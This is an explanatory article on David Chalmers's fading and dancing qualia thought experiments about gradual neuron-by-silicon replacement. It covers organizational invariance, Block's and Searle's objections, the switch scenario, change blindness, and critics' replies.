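# The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments for consciousness in gradually replaced brains

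## Functional duplicates and the possibility of missing or inverted experience

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments are thought experiments about what would happen to a person's consciousness if surgeons replaced the brain's neurons, a few at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. The philosopher David Chalmers published the two together in 1995. He concluded that the person's experience would neither fade nor change, and that a silicon copy of a brain would feel everything the original feels if it copied the brain's workings closely enough. This conclusion is far from universally accepted. Some philosophers hold that consciousness needs the right biochemistry, and others that a silicon copy might well feel something, though not what a human feels.

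A brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular brain works by computing the states of its parts. If experience survives the move from neurons to chips, then a lack of living tissue does not by itself stop an emulation from being conscious. That possibility raises a question Speaks (2018) asks his students in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, which is whether people would have the same moral obligations to such a machine as they have to one another.

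### Qualia and functional organization

Qualia are what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. A camera with a simple program can sort red cards from blue ones, but this ability does not establish whether it has qualia, that is, whether the cards look any way to it.

Most people in the debate accept that qualia depend somehow on the physical world. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) separates two questions about this dependence. The first is whether the physical facts guarantee experience with absolute necessity or only through a law of nature, like the one linking mass to gravity. The second, which he takes up, is which physical properties qualia depend on. Others had proposed the brain's biochemistry or its quantum mechanics, while Chalmers proposes its functional organization, the pattern of causal dependence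 among its parts.

Chalmers defines a functional organization by a number of abstract parts, a number of possible states for each part, and a set of rules. The rules fix how the state of each part depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the earlier states of the parts. The definition leaves everything else open, including what the parts are and what their states consist of.

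A toy system makes this easier to hold on to. Take three units, A, B and C, each either on or off, with one input and one output, and let time move in steps. A is on if the input was on one step earlier. B is on if A was on one step earlier. C is on if A and B were both on one step earlier, and the output is on if C was on one step earlier. Those four rules, with the list of units and states, are the whole organization. The system signals, after a delay, that its input has stayed on for two steps running. Here is what happens if the input is on at steps 0 and 1 and off from then on:

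| Step | Input | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | on | off |
| 4 | off | off | off | off | on |

An electrician could build this from three relays, which are switches that a current opens and closes. The input would be a push-button and the output a bulb, and C would close only when current arrived from both A and B. A plumber could build it from three water valves, with open for on and shut for off. The input would be a tap and the output a small water wheel, and C would have a spring so stiff that only the combined pressure from A's and B's pipes could open it. Both machines would need a timer to keep the steps apart. The table is true of both. In Chalmers's terms, each realizes the organization, meaning that one can divide it into the right number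 of parts with the right number of states, and the causal dependencies among those parts match the rules.

Realizing a causal organization takes more than showing the right sequence of states. A film of the relays would show the same sequence of ons and offs, but A and B being on in the film would not cause C to come on, and a viewer who pressed the button at a different moment would change nothing on the screen. The film only records one run of a system that realized the organization.

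Two systems with the same organization can still differ in experience, because they can follow the same rules while in different states. The relays might be at step 3 while the valves are at step 0. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, who may share his organization in the loose sense but certainly does not share his experiences. He therefore reserves the term "functional isomorph" for a system that has the same organization as another and is in the corresponding state at the same time.

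A system has different organizations depending on how finely one divides it. This fineness is the grain of the description. A brain probably has two parts if one counts only hemispheres, and about a hundred billion if one counts neurons. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He usually works with neurons, though one could dispute whether they are fine enough.

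Chalmers calls his principle organizational invariance. It holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any functional isomorph of it, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same experiences. This rules out a world in which the three relays feel something while the valves, in the same state at the same moment, feel nothing or something else. Because the principle is conditional, it gives no reason to think that the relays feel anything.

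### Which kind of possibility matters

Whether a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience may depend on the sense of "could". Something is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction. It is empirically possible (also called "naturally" or "nomologically" possible) if the actual laws of nature allow it. A spaceship that overtakes a beam of light in empty space is logically possible but, as far as anyone knows, not empirically possible.

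Chalmers grants that an isomorph without experience is conceivable and may be logically possible. He thinks this alone would refute some theories, such as analytic functionalism and the view that an experience is identical with a functional property. Analytic functionalism holds that words such as "pain" just mean whatever state plays a certain functional role, so an isomorph without pain would be a contradiction in terms.

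Organizational invariance is a more modest claim, a proposed law about how experience and organization are related in the actual world. Being able to coherently imagine the law failing is not evidence against it, just as being able to coherently imagine a world without relativity is not evidence against relativity. Many people already reason this way about perfect physical copies. They can conceive of an atom-for-atom copy of a person with no inner life, but they still expect that any real copy would be conscious.

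People who disagree about the metaphysics of mind can therefore agree on the principle. A property dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical facts and joined to them by laws of nature, can accept invariance as one of those laws. A physicalist, who thinks experience is nothing over and above the physical facts, can accept invariance as a guide to which physical facts matter for experience. But a physicalist who identifies the experience of red with a particular chemical process in neurons must reject the principle, because on that view a chip without the process lacks the experience. This is an example of a biological theory of consciousness, meaning any view on which experience requires living or neural material as well as the right functional organization. Biological theories are the natural opponents of the two arguments, and many of their defenders are firm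 physicalists.

### A nation, some water pipes and a swapped spectrum

Speaks describes two options for an opponent of the principle, using the example of a robot that duplicates a person. The opponent can say that the robot has no experience at all or that it has experience of a very different kind. Philosophers call these supposed cases absent qualia and inverted qualia.

The best-known case for absent qualia comes from Ned Block, who observed that the population of China could, if given suitable instructions, realize the functional organization of a brain. Each person would do the work of around a hundred neurons, since there are about a hundred billion neurons to cover and a billion or so people. They would pass signals to one another by radio and together run an artificial body. Block found it bizarre to suppose that following these instructions would give the nation as a whole a mind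 of its own, in addition to those of its citizens.

John Searle reached a similar verdict from a different starting point. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols. Some critics replied that a program might instead simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle responded by imagining the man operating a huge set of water pipes and valves arranged like the speaker's neurons. The man follows the program to decide which valves to open. Searle thought it obvious that nothing in this system understands Chinese.

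The encyclopedia's entry points out that the two stories support their conclusion differently. In the original room, the evidence was that the man himself would not understand. In the version with pipes, the man only operates the waterworks, and the conclusion rests on the bare intuition, which the entry traces to Leibniz, that waterworks do not understand things.

Searle argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that a thinking machine needs internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, and that no program supplies them by itself. He does not claim that only neurons can think. In Scientific American (1990), he allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible, for all anyone knows. But he denies that the right functional organization is enough, and that denial alone conflicts with organizational invariance.

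Arguments for inverted qualia usually use colour as the example. Two people sort paint samples identically and both call ripe tomatoes red, but when they look at a tomato, one has the experience that the other has when looking at a clear sky. Each learned the word "red" by being shown red things, so the difference doesn't show in their speech. Chalmers cites Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan for arguments along these lines, and in some versions the two people are functional isomorphs. If functional isomorphs can differ in this way, the right organization might still guarantee some experience, but the kind of experience would depend on something else, perhaps the details of the neurons.

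These cases prove little about empirical possibility. Chalmers replies to Block and Searle that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, and yet they do. If our sense of oddness is wrong about brains, it is a poor guide to nations and water pipes. The reply is fair, but it only removes a reason to doubt that such systems could be conscious, without giving a reason to believe it. An opponent can add that each of us knows from our own case that neurons can give rise to consciousness, while nobody has that sort of knowledge about a nation.

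Experiment looks unlikely to help either. A functional isomorph is disposed to say the same things as the original, so it will insist that it sees red even if its experience is missing or inverted. Chalmers describes the result as a stand-off, with intuitions on each side and little to decide between them. He aimed to show that anyone who believes in absent or inverted qualia has to accept further consequences that are much harder to believe. He did not claim to end the stand-off with a proof, and he remarks that in this field one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that only one being in the world is conscious. He compares his cases to Schrödinger's cat, which refutes no interpretation of quantum mechanics but which every interpretation has to deal with.

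### Neuron replacement before 1995

When Chalmers used the scenario of gradual replacement, which he calls "relatively familiar", it had already been in print for fifteen years, mostly in arguments against Searle.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the gradual replacement scenario in a 1980 commentary on Searle's Chinese room paper. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, he imagined integrated circuit chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each chip with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. You would go on speaking exactly as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn was spelling out what he took Searle to be committed to, which he found astonishing, rather than making a prediction of his own. If meaning depends on causal powers that two functionally identical systems need not share,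 a person's words can lose their meaning while nothing in the person's functioning changes. Pylyshyn objected that Searle had given no argument for locating the difference at a level that a functional description could not capture.

Pylyshyn's example is about meaning, specifically whether words refer to anything, and he set questions about qualia aside. He used the word "eventually" to cover every stage between the first chip and the last, and did not describe what any of those stages would be like for the patient.

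Steven Savitt returned to the dispute in 1982 with a short comment in the same journal, "Searle's demon and the brain simulator reply", which Chalmers lists among the earlier discussions of replacement. Savitt drew on Searle's exchanges with two of the original commentators, John Haugeland and William Lycan. Searle (1982) responded to Savitt and several other critics in *The Chinese room revisited*.

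Tom Cuda turned the discussion to consciousness in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985), whose title refers to the prejudice that only neurons can produce consciousness. The paper opposes Searle's claim that functional equivalence to a human being, even in the formal structure of the neuron firings, is not sufficient for conscious states. Searle had objected that a brain simulator, in which non-biological hardware plays the functional role of each neuron, reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out the causal properties that give a brain its mental states. Chalmers lists Cuda's paper, like Savitt's, among the earlier discussions of replacement, and extends the procedure to connect Block's nation to an ordinary brain. Homunculi, tiny imaginary people, could take over from the neurons one at a time until a crowd of them has replaced every neuron. A critic who denies that the crowd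 has experience must then explain what happened to the experience of the person whose neurons were replaced.

Later versions use different equipment. The encyclopedia's entry describes a patient called Otto, whose failing neurons are replaced one by one with artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. The outside world will notice no difference, and the entry raises the question of whether Otto will. Searle's own replacement story, from 1992, ends much less happily than his critics had in mind. Chalmers focused on patients partway through the same series of operations, who everyone agrees are still conscious and who still describe their experience in the same words as before.

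## The fading qualia argument

Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that his opponents are right and the laws of nature allow a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person to have no experience. He then asks what would happen at the stages between the person and the isomorph. In the 1995 version the person is Chalmers himself, but later versions call the person Dave. The silicon copy is called Robot.

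The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon functional isomorph of Dave, is empirically possible and has no experience.
2. Then a series of functional isomorphs runs from Dave to Robot, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last.
3. Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience must either end abruptly or fade.
4. It is very implausible that experience would end abruptly.
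5. It is very implausible that experience would fade, because a rational, attentive, conscious person would then be systematically wrong about what they were experiencing.
6. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

Speaks teaches a shorter version with two premises: first, if absent qualia are empirically possible, then so are fading qualia; second, fading qualia are not empirically possible. This version is easier to remember, but its first premise relies on the case against qualia ending abruptly without stating it. The conclusion of both versions is only that Robot has some experience, so Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red.

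Some defenders of biological theories actually believe the argument's opening assumption. For example, *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that even a perfect mimic would feel nothing, because it would lack the metabolism through which living systems constantly rebuild themselves.

### From Dave to Robot

Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a silicon chip that does the same local job. The neighbouring neurons communicate through electrical signals and chemical ions, but the chip computes on digital signals. Transducers therefore convert incoming signals into digital form, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals. If the chip has the right input-output function, the neighbouring neurons behave as before and Dave's functional organization stays the same.

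Next the surgeons replace a neuron beside the first one. The two chips do not need chemicals to communicate with each other, so the surgeons remove the converters between them and join them with an ordinary digital connection. As the surgeons replace more neurons, the patches of silicon grow, and no biochemistry remains inside them. Converters remain only where silicon meets neurons and, once every neuron has been replaced, only where the system meets the body. Removing the others matters to the argument because if they all stayed in place, the finished brain would still be full of signalling chemicals, and a defender of a biological theory could attribute any remaining experience to those chemicals.

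Chalmers leaves open whether glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, contribute to its processing. If they do, the surgeons replace them too.

### If experience ended abruptly

If a system with forty billion chips had experience as vivid as Dave's, and the system with one more chip had none, replacing a single neuron would eliminate all experience. Chalmers calls this suddenly disappearing qualia. He objects that any such cut-off would be arbitrary, whether it came with half the neurons left or a quarter. He also points out that surgeons could switch back and forth between the crucial neuron and its chip, making all the person's experience blink on and off.

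The blinking may be less bizarre than it sounds. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that ordinary experience might itself consist of separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps, because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

Chalmers's main objection is that an abrupt end to experience would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. He argues that in all the fundamental laws known so far, quantities depend continuously on one another, so a gradual change in one never makes another jump between values. He sees no reason why the laws linking brains to experience should be the only exception.

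Chalmers answers the objection that small causes often have large effects by noting that the dependence in such cases is still continuous. For example, the slightest nudge can determine whether a pencil balanced on its point falls left or right, but its tilt half a second later varies gradually with the nudge, and some nudge would produce any tilt in between. The sensitivity results from many gradual dependencies, which cannot add up to a true jump, however many there are. If experience depended on neurons in this way, some intermediate systems would have intermediate experience, so experience would fade.

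Neurons are replaced one at a time, though, so a steep enough continuous law could take a person from vivid experience to none in a single replacement. Chalmers replies that the surgeons could replace the crucial neuron a piece at a time. Then either the person's experience is faded while the neuron is half silicon, or replacing a few molecules eliminates it all at once, which is even harder to believe.

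*Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* gives the counterexample of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time. Eventually the vase falls and smashes. The fall breaks no continuous law, since the vase passes through every height on its way down, but it shows that a gradual cause can have an outcome with no lasting halfway stage. The fading qualia argument depends on a halfway stage that lasts long enough for somebody to be wrong about it. Chalmers admits that he cannot disprove an abrupt ending. Other critics look for an alternative to the two outcomes, either in vagueness about what counts as a brain or in systems that tip suddenly from one stable state to another.

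### Joe at the basketball game

Dave is at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting, the air smells of junk food, and Dave has a throbbing headache. Every other system in the series is in the same situation and receives the same signals from its eyes and ears.

Joe is a system about halfway along the series, whose experience has faded considerably but not disappeared. Red experience might fade to nothing in many ways, some of them unimaginable, so Chalmers picks one as an example. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe sees pale pink. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a very mild twinge. He has also lost distinctions, so a scarlet shirt and a crimson one may look exactly alike to him. Some of these losses must come before experience disappears, because if the brightness and all the distinctions lasted until the final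 moment and then vanished together, experience would end abruptly rather than fade.

None of this affects what Joe does, because he is Dave's functional isomorph. He exclaims about the bright red uniforms and complains about the noise. He can sort the scarlet shirt from the crimson one, and he says they look different. On a functional account of judgment, to judge something is to be in a state that plays a certain role in one's thinking. Joe is in all the same functional states as Dave, so on this account he sincerely judges that he sees bright red. Looking more carefully would not correct his judgment, because he would still reach the same one as Dave.

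The order of the operations makes little difference to the problem. Mogensen considers surgeons who replace all the neurons that encode visual information before any others. One might expect Joe to lose his visual experience first and keep his auditory experience. He would then be fully conscious of the sound of the crowd while insisting, wrongly, that he could see the players.

Chalmers rejects fading because he thinks that a rational, attentive, conscious being is not systematically wrong about its own experience. The argument depends mostly on this premise. It applies only to conscious beings because Robot, if it has no experience, can hardly be mistaken about it. Chalmers remarks that "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". It applies only to rational beings because he accepts that damage to a person's reasoning can produce almost any false belief, as in patients who are blind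 and deny it. It applies only to attentive beings because distracted people miss things. Joe can meet all three conditions, since he is conscious, reasons as well as Dave does and may be staring straight at the shirts.

Chalmers offers the premise as an empirical generalization from familiar cases, in which conscious people can usually judge their experience accurately. He does not claim that the alternative is contradictory. But the familiar cases all involve ordinary brains, and how well the generalization applies to a brain that is half silicon is open to dispute.

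Nobody has a clear everyday example of experience fading while every ability stays the same, as it does in Joe's case. People gradually lose experience when they fall asleep, but they also respond more slowly and do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. (If they start to dream they may believe this, but then they probably are having intense experiences.) Comparisons between species follow the same pattern. A dog's experience of colour is presumably poorer than a human's, and a dog is also worse at telling colours apart. Experience would presumably dwindle along the evolutionary line from humans back towards trilobites, and so would the abilities that go with it.

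Some theorists still seem committed to fading qualia. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) distinguishes three possible results of gradual replacement, in which consciousness suddenly vanishes, fades or persists. According to the paper, the position of the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch leads directly to fading. Tononi and Koch would then have to explain why Joe never notices his consciousness fading.

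### Searle's trapped patient

Joe is deluded only if he believes what he says. In a thought experiment from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the patient knows what is happening to him.

Searle imagines a patient who is going blind as his brain deteriorates. Doctors plug silicon chips into his visual cortex, and as the deterioration continues, they add more until silicon has replaced his whole brain. Searle considers several outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue as before, or it might continue while his body slowly became paralysed. In the case that concerns Chalmers, the patient's experience shrinks while his outward behaviour stays normal. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he can no longer control, reporting a red object.

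If Joe were like this patient, his experience could fade without his being wrong about it, because he would have true beliefs about the fading that he never expressed in speech.

Searle wanted the story to show that consciousness and behaviour can occur without each other. He offered this only as a logical possibility, and thought it "empirically absurd" that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He also held much less fixed than Chalmers does. His chips preserve the patient's outward behaviour and the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole, but he does not require each chip to do the job of the neuron it replaced. This makes the story easy to imagine, because the rest of the old brain can go on thinking its own thoughts, unable to speak, while the chips run the body. But the surviving neurons would then be firing in new ways, so the patient would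 not be a functional isomorph of anybody with normal sight, and therefore not a counterexample to organizational invariance.

Searle and Chalmers again disagreed about the difference between behaviour and organization in The New York Review of Books (1997). Searle cited patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be completely paralysed but fully conscious. He argued that they have the same functional organization as unconscious people because they behave the same way. Chalmers replied online that only the behaviour is the same, since a great deal happens inside a conscious paralysed patient's head that doesn't happen inside an unconscious patient's.

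The trapped patient therefore helps Searle's case only if he has the same organization as before, down to the neurons. Chalmers argues that such a patient could not form the new beliefs, because there is "no room" for them in the system. The patient's horror would have to show up somewhere in the brain's processing, even if it never affected his behaviour, and nothing in the processing has changed. The new beliefs cannot be in the remaining neurons, which are doing what they did when the patient believed he could see. Cuda (1985) had made a similar point about his own replacement story, in which each remaining neuron is always in the state it would have been in if nobody had removed any others. The new beliefs cannot be in the chips either, since Searle would not credit the chips with thoughts.

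The strength of this reply depends on what determines beliefs. Searle can agree that a new belief requires some physical change, because half of the patient's brain is now silicon. To rule out the new beliefs, Chalmers has to assume that beliefs depend on functional organization and not on the material that realizes it, which amounts to organizational invariance for beliefs. Mogensen makes a similar assumption explicit when he sets out the argument. He writes that Joe cannot notice his faded experience if noticing is a kind of cognitive processing that the brain's functional organization fixes.

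Many philosophers who doubt that organization is enough for pain would accept that it is enough for belief. Believing that it is raining seems to be largely a matter of taking an umbrella, expecting wet streets and so on. Searle would disagree, because he thinks that understanding and belief require the right causal powers just as much as experience does.

Chalmers can defend the assumption without relying on functionalism. The trapped patient would be possible only under a very odd law of nature. Under that law, an organization made of neurons would produce thoughts about a nice basketball game, while the same organization partly in silicon would produce the thought "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" The new thoughts would also have to be true and make sense together. The patient hears the question, realizes that he cannot see, tries to answer and is amazed to fail. Each of those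 thoughts leads to the next, but no corresponding sequence of events takes place in his brain. It is hard to see why changing the material would produce those particular thoughts. This reply seems to me decisive against the possibility of a patient who keeps the same organization but has a separate stream of thoughts.

This reply works less well if Joe gains no new beliefs but simply loses old ones, so that he might eventually say "I see bright red" without believing it. That would require only that silicon support neither experience nor beliefs about experience, not a law that produces horrified thoughts. Some philosophers also hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's experience, which would give them a reason to expect the experience and the beliefs about it to disappear together. Joe would then not be massively mistaken, but he would still be a conscious person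 who could not form a correct judgment about the pale pink he sees. Chalmers would find that implausible too, but it is less strange than Joe being massively mistaken, and an opponent might find it easier to accept.

### Heaps, engineering and proof

An argument that moves from a brain to a machine in tiny steps can look like the sorites, the old puzzle of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. The corresponding argument about consciousness would be that Dave is conscious, that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

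Chalmers does not use the middle premise. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that experience could fade along the series, so that one small replacement might remove the last faint trace of it. He rejects the cases in the middle because Joe would have to be wrong about everything he experiences. Someone could accept that consciousness has borderline cases, as heaps do, and still find Joe's case unbelievable. Mogensen agrees that the argument is not a sorites, but thinks vagueness offers a way to resist it.

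A more practical objection is that nobody can perform these operations and perhaps nobody ever will. Chalmers replies that the obstacles are technical and not laws of nature. Artificial limbs already exist, and he sees no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle. Even if the chips were too big to fit inside a skull, gradual replacement could surely work between some other pair of systems. An objector would then have to say that organizational invariance holds for those systems but fails for brains, which would make a copy's consciousness depend on whether there was enough room for the chips during replacement.

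The objection is more serious if silicon cannot do a neuron's job at all, perhaps because no computation can reproduce what neurons do. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this. If it were true, Robot could not exist. Organizational invariance would not be refuted, because it applies only to functional isomorphs, but it would be much less interesting, since it would no longer give anyone a reason to think that a silicon system could be conscious. Mogensen notes that the principle is consistent with the brain's only possible isomorphs being made of neurons, glia and the like.

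Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument and not a proof, since an opponent can still accept a brute jump in the laws of nature or a person like Joe. He finds both much less plausible than the alternative, "other things being equal". Other things are not equal for opponents who already have strong reasons to think that experience needs living tissue. They have to weigh those reasons against the strangeness of Joe, and might sensibly decide that a person with a half-silicon brain would be like him.

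## The dancing qualia argument

The fading qualia argument leaves open the possibility that Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. Chalmers designed the dancing qualia argument to rule this out. He also thought it gave a better reason than the fading qualia argument to reject absent qualia.

### Why the fading argument does not rule out inversion

Suppose that Dave sees red, Robot sees blue, and the systems between them see shades of purple. The system halfway along looks at the shirts, has a vivid purple experience and calls it "red". Chalmers finds this less strange than Joe's mistake, because this system's experience is as vivid as it believes, and the scarlet and crimson shirts do look different to it. It uses the word "red" for an experience that Dave would not call red, but so does anyone with an inverted spectrum. If complete inversion is possible, partial inversion is no harder to believe.

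Chalmers looks for a mistake by giving one person both experiences in quick succession. Someone who has always seen purple and called it "red" need not be wrong about anything. But if a person's red experience turns blue while they stare at a shirt, and they believe nothing has changed, they are wrong about their own experience.

### From red to blue in ten steps

Chalmers considers the series at intervals of a tenth of the brain rather than one neuron at a time. The brain has a hundred billion neurons, so replacing one might change the colour too little for anyone to notice, and missing such a change would not be a mistake. He argues that red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable jumps to lead from one to the other, so at least one jump must be large enough for a person to notice if they had the experiences on both sides of it.

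Suppose, for illustration, that 60 just-noticeable steps separate red from blue, where each step is the smallest change in colour that a person can detect. If each of the ten replacements shifted the experience by less than 6 steps, the total shift would be less than 60 and the series would never reach blue. So at least one replacement must shift it by 6 steps or more. The shifts need not be equal, and a single replacement could produce the whole change. A detour through green would only add to the total distance.

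In general, if *D* steps separate two experiences and surgeons make *n* equal replacements, at least one replacement shifts the experience by *D*/*n* steps or more. The size of each replacement therefore matters:

| Share of brain replaced each time | Number of replacements | Minimum size of the largest shift, if red and blue are 60 steps apart | Inversions that could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
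| 1% | 100 | 0.6 steps | under 100 steps |
| 5% | 20 | 3 steps | under 20 steps |
| 10% | 10 | 6 steps | under 10 steps |
| 25% | 4 | 15 steps | under 4 steps |
| 50% | 2 | 30 steps | under 2 steps |

Larger replacements guarantee a more obvious change in experience, but they make it less clear that the person stays the same. If a switch exchanged half of Dave's brain for silicon, an opponent could say it had created a new person, who would have no reason to notice any change. Chalmers thinks the argument might still work with 20 or 25 per cent of the brain replaced. He uses a tenth, though he attaches no special importance to that figure.

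Dave and Bill are the systems on either side of a noticeable jump. They differ only in one small region, where Dave has neurons and Bill has a silicon circuit that does the same job. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that Dave sees red and Bill sees blue, though Bill's experience might be only a few steps away from Dave's.

But the noticeable jump may not come at the start of the series. If it came at the fifth replacement, the person in Dave's position would already have a brain that was two-fifths silicon. An opponent could then object, as in Joe's case, that everything we know about how well people judge their experience comes from ordinary brains.

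### The switch

Surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Dave's head as a backup for the corresponding neurons. The neurons and the silicon circuit receive the same signals, so they go through corresponding states, but a switch selects which one sends signals to the rest of the brain.

Before anyone flips the switch, Dave still sees red, because the backup circuit plays no part in his brain's processing. Flipping the switch disconnects the neurons and connects the backup chips. Dave is now just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons, which the surgeons could destroy if their presence seemed to matter. Since Bill sees blue, Dave now sees blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes his experience "dance" between red and blue.

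Dave notices nothing, because the chips send the same signals the neurons would have sent, and the rest of his brain carries on as if nobody had touched the switch. He does not jump, exclaim or lose his train of thought. Chalmers also rules out a silent thought such as "My qualia just flipped", for the same reason he gave against Searle's claim that the trapped patient would form new beliefs.

The whole argument, then, has six steps:

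1. Suppose that Dave, who sees red, could have a silicon functional isomorph that sees blue.
2. Then somewhere between them are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
3. A switch between the two versions of the differing circuit would give one person both experiences in turn.
4. The switch would not change the person's functional organization, so the person would not notice the change.
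5. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying full attention would be unable to notice such a change.
6. So it is extremely implausible that Dave's isomorph sees blue.

The argument also works against absent qualia. If Robot has no experience, then somewhere in the series two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in how vivid their experience is. Flipping the switch would change someone's experience from vivid to tepid and back without their noticing.

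Chalmers suggests that somebody could in principle perform this experiment on him. He predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that organization determines qualia. He admits that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. That seems too generous. Vacchablogga's *fading qualia*, a post on a pseudonymous philosophy blog, points out that both sides predict the same report. Even if the subject's own experience counted as evidence during the experiment, he would have the same beliefs afterward whatever he had experienced.

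### Whether everyone's qualia might be dancing

Chalmers also argues that if dancing qualia are possible, they may be happening to everyone all the time. The molecules in your neurons constantly move and change. Evolution has presumably kept the neurons' functions fairly stable, because survival depends on them, but there is no such reason for their other physical properties to stay constant. If qualia depended on those other properties, your experience of red might be changing from moment to moment. Anyone who thinks that Dave could miss the change from red to blue can't rule this out by saying that you would notice.

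This argument has less force against biological theories than Chalmers suggests. One can identify the experience of red with a certain chemical process without holding that every molecular detail matters. The process stays the same when one potassium ion replaces another, but it is gone when a chip replaces the neuron. A type of chemical process is therefore a principled place to draw a line, contrary to Chalmers's claim that only functional organization is. His argument is a bigger problem for a theory on which qualia depend on something that varies from moment to moment, such as the exact positions of molecules.

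Defenders of biological theories still have to explain how they know that their own qualia are steady. They cannot know this by introspection, since Dave would reach the same conclusion whether or not his qualia were dancing. Vacchablogga argues that they cannot appeal to evolution either, because a creature that is wrong about its experience will have just as many offspring as a functionally identical creature that is right. They can reply that the relevant chemistry is steady and that their theory therefore predicts steady experience, but to find out which chemistry is relevant, they would first have to trust people's judgments about their own experience.

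### Speed, mild inversions and the edge of vision

Chalmers concedes that the argument leaves some gaps. One concerns speed. If an isomorph runs a thousand times faster than Dave, surgeons cannot put one of its circuits into Dave's head and expect the circuit to work with his neurons. They could still use a slowed-down version of the isomorph. The argument would then show that the slow version sees what Dave sees, but it would not rule out the possibility that speeding it up changes red to blue. Chalmers finds it arbitrary that speed would invert qualia when nothing else could. (He also concedes a gap about systems with different histories.)

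Another gap concerns very mild inversions. If Dave sees dark red and Robot sees a slightly darker red, ten unnoticeable jumps might be enough to get between them. Dave would then be right not to notice anything when the switch flipped. Chalmers replies that colour experience probably does not depend equally on the whole brain. If it depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could replace that area at once and still leave over nine-tenths of the brain alone. The whole inversion would then happen in one jump, which Dave ought to notice if it was noticeable at all.

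This reply depends on an assumption about the brain that could turn out to be false. The resulting gap in the argument would not be very important, because an opponent who used it would concede that a silicon copy of Dave has almost exactly his experiences. Chalmers adds that it would be odd for the world to allow tiny inversions but no large ones.

Finally, the argument applies only to experiences that a person is attending to. Unattended colours at the edge of Dave's visual field might flip from red to green without his noticing. But they would have to flip back whenever he attended to them, or he would be in the situation that Chalmers finds incredible. On this view, the material of the brain would affect only unattended experiences, which looks contrived.

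### Change blindness

People sometimes miss large changes even when they seem to be paying attention, which psychologists call change blindness. In one kind of demonstration, something briefly interrupts a conversation and a different person takes one speaker's place. Some people carry on talking without noticing. Change blindness makes Dave's failure to notice the switch look less absurd.

Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, uses change blindness to support the claim that people have false beliefs about their own visual experience. People think they see the whole scene in rich detail, but if they fix their gaze on one point, they struggle to identify objects held up at the edge of their vision or name their colours. Frankish explains that people's eyes constantly dart around to pick up details, so they mistake details that are available for details they already see.

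If this is right, when people miss a change in a scene, the detail that changed may never have been part of their experience, so they may not be missing a change in their experience. They overestimate how rich their experience is, which makes them more like Joe than Dave.

Chalmers's principle is only that a rational, attentive person can notice a significant change in their experience. Ordinary change blindness does not refute this. Even if people's experience does change in those cases, they are able to notice the difference, and they usually see it straight away when someone points it out. Dave, by contrast, could know all about the switch, stare at a red shirt and listen to a surgeon count down to the flip, and he would still be unable to tell when his experience of the colour changed.

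Dave cannot notice any change in his experience because Chalmers set up the case that way. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, including any part responsible for introspection. Nobody would expect a person to notice if a scientist secretly moved their brain to a vat and supplied it with all the usual inputs. An opponent can say that we shouldn't expect Dave to notice either, while Chalmers would say that people know their own experience more directly than they know where their brains are.

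### One person or two

A more ambitious objection is that nobody in the story has dancing qualia. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*, consider a man called Bob who has a switch between his own visual cortex and a silicon copy. They call the whole system CarboBob when it uses the original cortex and SiliBob when it uses the copy. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue. Flipping the switch changes which system is talking, so the experience behind the reports changes, but it does not follow that either system experiences a change. In their view, Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change.

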